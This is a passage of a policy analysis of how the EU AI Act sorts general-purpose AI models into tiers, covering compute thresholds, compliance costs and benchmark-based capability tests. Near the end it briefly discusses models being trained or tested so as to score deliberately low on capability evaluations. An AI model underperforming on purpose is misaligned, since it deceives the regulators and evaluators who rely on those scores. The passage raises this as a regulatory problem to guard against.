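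The crash-test idea is appealing, but Google admitted that suitable evaluations were still immature. It wanted voluntary codes to settle which tests would decide a model's tier, which would have given companies much influence over their own obligations. Google also counted safeguards in a model's favour. The Commission later refused to do this when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. That seems wise for a model with published weights, since anyone who downloads it can remove many safeguards.

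Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) proposed scaling obligations mainly by a model's reach. All commercial and well-resourced developers would have disclosure duties, and heavier duties, including outside audits, would apply once a model had shown significant impact on society. The AI Office would set the threshold, perhaps by the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, or queries. The centre offered this as a compromise between the negotiators, not as its ideal law.

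Demonstrated impact is a fair basis for duties on bias or misinformation, but it comes too late for weapons, because a dangerous model would stay in the lower tier until many people were using it. Google's paper objected to counting users for much the same reason, arguing that people with malicious intent will seek out a harmful tool whether or not it is popular.

Smaller and open developers wanted other dividing lines. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the industry association European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies argued that any fixed compute threshold would need constant updating and be easy to circumvent. They proposed dividing models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would only have to document its model, test it internally and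 cooperate with the authorities. A closed developer would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, Stability AI, known for its open image generators, complained that Parliament's text treated a lone researcher sharing an improved version of an existing model like a corporation releasing a powerful new one. The company wanted Article 28b to apply to open models only if someone used them, or meant them to be used, in a high-risk system such as recruitment software.

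The lone researcher is a good example of a misplaced burden. But neither dividing line works for misuse, because nobody publishes a model intending a terrorist to use it, and describing a model's risks in full doesn't remove them.

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that the risks lay in applications of AI and not in the models, and they rejected a two-tier system. They proposed that every developer publish a "model card" describing its model's capabilities, limits and security test results. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could add them later if developers kept breaking the code of conduct. According to The Decoder, the three governments worried that a code binding only the big, mainly American providers would make customers trust smaller European ones less. Relief for small firms has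 this drawback because it can look like a lower standard.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Article 28b to apply in full to all foundation model developers, and wanted accredited outsiders to assess each model before release. It argued that research on auditing in other industries consistently finds that self-assessments, and audits by firms the company has hired, are of lower quality than accredited or government audits. Under its proposal, the AI Office could add duties for the most capable models or exempt open models built for the public benefit. Google called universal outside testing disproportionate, citing a shortage of qualified testers, the risk to trade secrets and the lack of settled methods.

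Google's complaint about testers is much stronger if 400 companies need them than if ten do, so which duties are practical depends partly on the choice of tiers. Mandatory outside assessment looks reasonable for The Future Society's top tier and wasteful for its bottom one. The plan from the three governments put little burden on anyone, but during the period without sanctions, a developer tempted to cut corners would have had little reason to obey it. In December the negotiators settled on two tiers, with compute as the main trigger.

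### What compliance costs

Mistral, the French developer, warned that the law could ruin it. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued on Mistral's behalf that European start-ups lacked the resources to comply. Stanford CRFM challenged companies that made such claims to name the items that were so expensive.

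The Stanford researchers judged that 13 of the 16 disclosures on their own list for the lower tier would have minimal cost, because developers already collect the information for business reasons. They expected some cost for the other three: describing data sources, summarising the data, and reporting risks and mitigations. They left out legal fees, which may be most of a small firm's compliance costs, and they could not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier.

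The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for foundation models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers Article 28b. Its totals assume that a company adds five people for at least three months of internal evaluation at San Francisco salaries, pays for an outside evaluation that it may fail and have to repeat, and spends a flat €360,000 on documentation and quality management.

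| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The shares are low partly because the investment column includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. Stability AI's paper cites OpenAI's figure of $100 million for training GPT-4. A compliance cost of about €1 million is roughly 1% of that, which is still little for a company like OpenAI. The Future Society was not neutral either, and used the estimate to call for stricter rules.

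A bigger problem is that the estimate is for a draft of the Act. It leaves out protecting a model's weights against theft, which the final Act requires in the upper tier, and it assumes that the company already has a team testing its models. CSET judges that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice goes far beyond current industry practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the code gives no cost for this work but describes assessing and mitigating systemic risks as deserving "significant investment of time and resources". The real cost in the upper tier is therefore probably well above €1 million. Even at ten times The Future Society's figure, it would be about 4% of the investment in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

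*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates with much higher percentages, up to €400,000 per system or model and as much as 17% of development costs. These appear to come from studies of the 2021 draft that estimated compliance costs for high-risk products such as recruitment tools. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. These sums are smaller than The Future Society's estimate for a foundation model, but they are a larger share of development costs because the projects are smaller too.

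A fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of a frontier developer's training budget each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that continued for three years, the compliance cost would shrink to about a fourteenth of its former share. For a company that keeps training at a fixed level, such as 10^25 FLOP, the share grows because computing gets cheaper and each training run costs less.

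O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a duty would take effect only once AI tools could do enough of the compliance work to bring its cost below a set level. Such tools might run evaluations, write the required reports and watch for security incidents, though they could not guard a data centre. The trigger could suit paperwork, where waiting a year does little harm. It is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities, because models might become able to help with weapons before they can do compliance work cheaply. A test worth €1 million to society is also worth requiring now if it costs less than that, even if its cost will fall later.

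### Relief for open-source and small developers

The final Act exempts open-source developers in the lower tier from the documentation duties, which fits the necessity test. Firms that build on an open model can examine it themselves, so a document describing it adds less than it would for a closed model. They can learn very little about the training data from the weights, however, which is a reason to keep the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory.

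The relief covers fewer models than the everyday meaning of "open" suggests. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, so under the guidelines even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, would not qualify.

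The EU AI Act gives model providers limited relief for being small. Under Recital 109 of its preamble, compliance should take account of a provider's size, and start-ups should have simpler ways to comply, without excessive cost. A recital helps courts and regulators interpret the law but doesn't create an exemption. For most breaches of the Act, the 2024 text limits a small firm's fine to the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. The separate article on fines for model providers has no such rule, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount.

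None of the open-source relief applies in the upper tier, and Mozilla's waiver did not make it into the law. If the 40-person company trains its open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it must provide a copyright policy and a training summary, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. If it uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which might take two more weeks on the same rented chips, the Act presumes systemic risk and the company has the same duties as OpenAI.

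## Training-compute thresholds and how they age

A model may hardly change in the two weeks of training that take it across the threshold, but the Act has to set the threshold somewhere. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for basing it on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, but its opinions are their own.

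### Why legislators count compute

Training with more compute usually produces a more capable model. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs tended to be better at predicting the next word. The link is looser after fine-tuning, when compute roughly indicates a model's average score across many tests but poorly predicts its performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness for a safety law, because making a nerve agent and breaking into a hospital's network are both single tasks.

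Before training starts, developers also know how much compute it will take, because they have already chosen the number of parameters and the amount of data, and have reserved the chips. They can test what the model can do only once it exists.

Outsiders can check a developer's declared training compute without seeing the model. Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep usage records for billing. A regulator could also investigate any model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the power to demand a cloud company's records.

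Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares developers who can't afford much of it. The JRC study cites a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. The Future Society's figure for a model of this size, €234 million, included buying the chips. But the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same training run would cost roughly $2 million in 2028, and quite small companies could afford to exceed the threshold.

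### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

The Act, whose wording Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* reproduces, presumes that a model above the 10^25 training-compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", even if nobody has tested for them. Without that presumption, someone would have to evaluate the model's capabilities with suitable technical tools.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Without it, the AI Office would have to show that the model did before any of the heavier duties applied, despite knowing far less about the model than the developer. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must base its argument on the model's capabilities.

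Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on badly chosen data, and the model is no better than a chatbot from 2022. The company can send the Commission its poor test results and ask to leave the upper tier. If another company makes an excellent model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that model is not presumed to belong in the upper tier, and it stays in the lower tier unless the Commission notices it and designates it. The procedure therefore lets developers seek a correction when the threshold covers too much, but it relies on the Commission to find the capable models that the threshold misses.

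### Two ways to count

One of the two methods in the JRC study starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × L × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, L is the length of the training run in seconds, and U is the share of peak speed the chips reach. U is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

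Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, they would pass 10^25 FLOP after 18 days and reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after 67 days.

The other method starts from the model and uses the rule of thumb that gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. The formula is C = 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, two of the six operations are used to predict the next token and four to calculate how to correct the prediction. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P counts only those parameters. A more detailed calculation for Llama, which accounts for some very long training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more.

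A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the size of its training data before training begins. A regulator needs the same information to check the figure, but companies like to keep it secret. Hardware records reveal less. They cover everything the chips did, which makes it hard to leave work out but also hard to tell how much compute each technique used. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method overall but would have developers report both figures, since a wide gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false report.

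Honest estimates also differ. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two methods disagreed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose combining the results, using a geometric mean in their main text and a harmonic mean in their annex. The choice of mean can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. For example, estimates of 0.85 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it. Epoch AI's estimates put several real models about this close to the threshold, with Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 and Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25.

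Deciding which computation to count is harder. The JRC proposal would include computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or makes training material specific to that model. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second category is needed. Working out each move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it, so counting only the learning would have missed nearly all the computation. The proposal would exclude failed experiments and ordinary data preparation, and would not require developers to itemise techniques that together used less than 20% of the total.

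### A fixed threshold fails in two directions

When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was near the top of the range for training compute. The largest training run of that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the figures Kumar and Manning use, or five times the threshold. In 2025, the largest run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continues, the upper tier will fill with models further and further behind the best ones.

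Developers get more capability from each operation as they improve their data and training methods. Estimates of the gain range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If efficiency triples each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind while staying far below the threshold.

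The table shows how a threshold of 10^25 would have to change to avoid each failure if the largest runs grow fivefold and efficiency triples each year.

| Years later | To stay equally close to the largest run | To keep catching the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two thresholds are more than 3,000 times apart, so no single number can serve both purposes. The figures in the right-hand column are also very uncertain. The last one would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the slowest estimate of efficiency gains and 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP with the fastest, which is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

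Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they expect 10^25 to catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would remove many models from the upper tier, but it would also miss more models that are highly capable despite being trained with less compute. If efficiency has tripled every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2026 is about as capable as one that would have taken 5.4 × 10^26 in 2023, more than ten times Gemini Ultra's compute. The Act currently presumes that the 2026 model poses systemic risk, but it would not do so with a threshold of 10^26.

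Lowering the threshold to keep covering a capability as it takes less compute to reach would bring in hundreds of models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of the models brought in would be old and weak, since a training run of a given size produced a much poorer model in 2022 than it does now. The JRC study mentions adding a date requirement to keep old models out, though this would make the rules more complicated.

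Which failure is worse depends on the purpose of the upper tier. The Act, in the 2024 wording reproduced by DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it. But the two developments it gives as examples support opposite changes. "Increased hardware efficiency" makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while "algorithmic improvements" allow small runs to produce more capable models, which is a reason to lower it.

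The JRC paper gives another argument for letting the threshold rise: a model that was once risky may become less so as society adapts, for instance because other AI models help to defend against it. This is plausible for cyber offence, where defenders can use a new model to find and repair the flaws that an attacker would exploit. It is much less convincing for a nerve agent, because defenders cannot repair the human body's vulnerability to it.

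### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by treating the world's AI computing as a budget that developers divide among models. They proceed as follows:

1. They project the total computing used for AI. One source suggests growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3, and they give the lower figure three times the weight, which makes about 4.1.
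2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
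5. They fill each size range with models until its share runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

They repeat this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
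| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The top two rows are running totals and the last row counts only new models, so they aren't directly comparable. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028, while 15 would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. The number passing the fixed threshold also rises every year, while a threshold tied to the largest run would give a regulator roughly the same amount of new work each year.

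Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only delay the growth in the number of models above it, by about two years. In the median projection, slightly more models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028 than exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, the actual count was above their median in three of the four years, and in 2021 it was 19 against a median of 9. The forecast of a steady 14 to 16 may therefore be too low. Their data also cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, which leads to undercounting. However, some of the models they count will never be on sale in the EU, which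 leads to overcounting for the EU market.

Epoch AI projected the number of models above 10^26 FLOP mainly from investment in computing and the number of models released each year. It expected 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast reaches 80 about a year later than Epoch AI's. For 2030, Epoch AI's low scenario gives 61 models and its high scenario 528. The scenarios differ in investment, in the total number of notable models released each year and in how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. By 2030, uncertainty about the total number of models affects the forecast more than uncertainty about investment does. Kumar and Manning also used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the broad agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data. Erben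 and colleagues' projections were even less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP for the year from August 2025.

Epoch AI's latest count is 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thinks used less, though it can't rule out that they used more. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the count is roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 models at the end of that year.

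Even this count involves a lot of guesswork. Many developers no longer publish enough to calculate their models' training compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

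### Capabilities that add little to the count

Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the compute of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Other methods have a model produce many answers and pick the best. Both approaches take more compute each time someone uses the model, but none of that compute is used for training. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a customer could still get better answers by paying for the model to work longer on each question.

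Erben and colleagues would exclude this kind of computing from a threshold for developers because it happens after the developer has released the model. That is a reasonable way to count compute, but it means that a model with a single FLOP count can be much more capable for some users than for others. The expense may put such capabilities out of reach of a lone novice, but it would not stop a hostile government.

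Developers can also improve a model after pre-training with relatively little compute, and this does count as training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its model R1 on this stage, and the model's reasoning improved far more than would be expected from a fifth more compute. In a more extreme case, the research institute AllenAI trained its model Tülu 405B to prefer the better of two answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

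On a standard set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% right. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% using only about 2% more compute. Small models like this still seem to be worse than large ones at reasoning across different subjects. A small amount of extra training may be better at adding one skill than at making a model more capable in general, but one skill could be enough to concern a regulator worried about chemical weapons.

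Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the student has 8 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 10^23 FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens takes another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which Erben and colleagues would count because the teacher's outputs are part of the student's training, but they would not count the teacher's own training. The student's total is therefore about a sixth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, although much of its capability comes from a teacher trained with four times the threshold.

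Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller version of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, regardless of its own training compute. But this classification only brings the model into the lower tier of obligations.

There is disagreement over whether a model's compute total should include the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Recital 111 of the Act's preamble lists generating this data among the activities that improve a model before release, which suggests that the computing should count. The JRC paper would exclude it if other developers could reuse the data. The paper points out that a developer might generate 100 answers and keep one, and it is unclear whether the other 99 should count. If it did count, a company that bought the data would also have a lower total than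 one that generated it, though their models would be identical. The paper's rule treats the two companies alike, but it also lets a smaller model gain a large model's abilities without adding any of the large model's computing to its total.

Erben and colleagues say compute thresholds would fail altogether if developers kept the same base models and improved them through later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. However, Bengio and colleagues found that the striking gains of that year in mathematics and science came largely without larger training runs, which looks like such a sign. This finding doesn't show that developers have stopped building larger base models, and Epoch AI still reports frontier compute growing about fivefold a year. But it does make the correlation between compute and capability, which justified the threshold in 2023, less reliable now.

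### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, since small models often outperform larger ones. Counting training compute also misses improvements from better data and methods. She found no clear scientific basis for the Act's 10^25 threshold or the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order, and she expected any fixed number to become obsolete quickly.

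Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already defended compute thresholds while accepting much of this. Their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its main title with the JRC study, argues that compute works as a first filter, picking out models that may be risky so that regulators can look at them more closely. If a better test follows, a crude filter can be useful even when most of the models it flags turn out not to be dangerous.

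Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models. It fits the AI Act less well, because the Act imposes all four upper-tier duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold. One of those duties is to evaluate the model, which is the closer look Heim and Koessler had in mind, but the developer must also secure the model and report incidents before anyone knows whether the evaluation will find a problem. The Act would work more like a filter if crossing the threshold triggered only the duty to evaluate, and the results determined which other duties applied.

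The filter argument is weaker against Hooker's point about small models, because regulators never look closely at a model the filter misses. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can designate such a model itself, so there is no need to lower the threshold. But they reply to her point about data quality by saying that adjustments to the threshold should reflect these improvements, which would mean lowering it. That is hard to reconcile with their first answer or with their recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26.

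Designation also has limits. The Commission first has to learn that a model is dangerous, and the model's developer has no duty under Article 55 to test for the danger. The model must also have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this requirement could exclude a small model in 2029 that is as capable as the best models of 2025, even if those capabilities include helping someone make a weapon.

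The JRC authors recommend no longer using compute to track a level of capability, and using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A cutoff based on rank doesn't need to be revised every time computing gets cheaper. The evidence also supports this more modest aim better. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which is within the JRC range. Epoch AI's *Large Scale AI Models* also defines frontier models by rank, but more strictly, as those among the top five by training compute when they came out.

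To set a threshold relative to the largest training runs, regulators need to know how large those runs are. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. Either growth at the top had paused or, more likely, companies had stopped revealing their figures. The AI Office can demand those figures, which Epoch AI cannot, but a developer starting a training run would still have to guess how far its rivals' runs would raise the threshold. Companies could also manipulate the threshold. If it were a tenth of the largest run, a company that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27 FLOP and might free its own older models from the upper tier.

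The JRC paper therefore proposes that a permanent expert body review the threshold as evidence comes in, considering the size of the largest training runs among other factors. That could keep the list of frontier models short and current. But if the distilled student model, at a sixth of today's threshold, could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, a regulator could find it only by looking at something other than compute.

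## Thresholds based on capability, reach or company size

In September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, California's governor asked a group of academics how the state should regulate such models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort the possible thresholds into four kinds:

- Developer-level thresholds depend on the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs.
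- Cost-level thresholds depend on what went into the model, such as money or training compute.
- Model-level thresholds depend on test results, such as how well a model finds flaws in software. US law limits lead in children's products in a similar way, by laboratory test.
- Impact-level thresholds depend on use. The EU's Digital Services Act counts a platform as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

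They recommend starting from the aim of the law. A threshold based on headcount or revenue may be right if the aim is to protect start-ups, but test results fit better if it is to prevent misuse. Lawmakers should then ask when the figure becomes available, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which can leave a regulator with very few filings and no way to tell who is in breach.

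### Capability

The AI Act already has a capability threshold. Under Article 51(1)(a), reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act doesn't name any benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) or set a passing score, so in practice classification depends mostly on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

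The Joint Research Centre's *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests how to fill this gap. Like the study on compute thresholds, it gives the views of outside experts and not those of the Commission. The method has four steps:

1. Run many models, weak and strong, on a varied basket of benchmarks.
2. Put the scores from each benchmark on a common scale.
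3. Find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, using a statistical technique called principal component analysis, and treat this as a measure of general capability.
4. Pick a reference model at the border of the upper tier, and compare every other model's combined score with it.

A trial with 33 models and four benchmarks gave this formula:

S = 2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98P − 5.25

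K is a model's score on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), G on GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), A on MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and P on HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each score is a fraction between 0 and 1. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gave a threshold of 0.99.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
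|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Using this test instead of compute would reverse how the Act classifies two of these models. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times 10^25 FLOP to train but does worse than GPT-4o on the test. Qwen2.5 72B took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk, yet it does better than GPT-4o.

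DeepSeek-R1, in the last row, was among the most capable models of early 2025, but it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The study acknowledges such failures and presents the trial only as a proof of concept. A regulator relying on these figures would have put R1 near the bottom of the list, and a developer that wanted to stay out of the upper tier could produce a similar result on purpose.

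To save money, the study would test models in stages. Models would first take MMLU-Pro, which most developers already run, and those scoring below a cutoff (65%, for illustration) would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only models that did well on those would go on to the more expensive tests of agents. As a rough guide, the study treats a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

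Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a similar approach for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. They would test the model in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combine the results into one measure of generality. They designed the approach to stay relevant for about two years.

#### When a benchmark stops working

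Benchmarks go out of date as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. GPT-4o and o1-preview are only 5 percentage points apart on HumanEval but 28 points apart on GPQA-diamond. Someone who saw only the HumanEval scores would think the two models were nearly equal.

Under the Joint Research Centre study's definition, a benchmark is saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. This seems too strict. According to the study, HumanEval may have stopped distinguishing between frontier models by May 2025, but the top three scores in the study's trial were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so HumanEval would have stayed in the basket of benchmarks.

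A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the study recommends for testing agents. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Scores might therefore never come within a point of 100%, even after the benchmark had stopped being useful. The Joint Research Centre study would let the regulator lower the ceiling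 for a benchmark that contains errors, but only after someone has found them.

The study recommends revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. That would help with saturation, but a developer whose training run lasts several months might start under one set of tests and finish under another.

The threshold can also move with the best models or stay fixed. The study used GPT-4o as its reference for February 2025 and described o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic by July. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, favours a moving definition because it reserves exceptional rules for the relatively few models that warrant them. This makes sense for a regulator with few staff, but a test of whether a model can help with nerve agents would still need a fixed pass mark.

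#### Finding out too late

A developer can't know a model's capabilities until it has at least partly trained the model, and even then it may miss some. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, the full range may become clearer only after a model is on the market. Unlike a compute trigger, a capability trigger is therefore hard to use for duties that should begin earlier, such as protecting the model's weights from theft during training.

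Another difficulty is that developers control much of the evidence about their models' capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Failing to look would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

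A developer could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run the tests in a way that hides the model's abilities. The Joint Research Centre study argues that a poor score damages a company's reputation, since customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. It also proposes banning training on the test questions and letting the regulator's results override the developer's.

Concern for their reputation discourages developers from deliberately scoring low on tests of mathematics and programming, but it does little for tests of weapons knowledge, because hardly any customer will leave over a low score in making nerve agents. The regulator's power to rerun tests therefore matters much more for dangerous capabilities.

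#### General ability and dangerous ability

The four benchmarks in the trial measure general ability, but a model can be mediocre at mathematics and still know a great deal about pathogens. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a double trigger that combines general tests with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. Every model would first take cheap general tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored well, showed a warning sign or were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers.

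The order keeps costs down. But Vanschoren's first round needs quick, reliable tests for manipulation and loss of control, and he describes tests for both as at an early stage. Tests for cyber offence are much more developed, with several established benchmarks.

Safety benchmarks also mix up capability and safeguards, which the Act keeps apart. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may be unable to do so, or a safeguard may be preventing it. Since the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, a test meant to trigger duties should measure what the model can do with its refusals removed.

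### Reach

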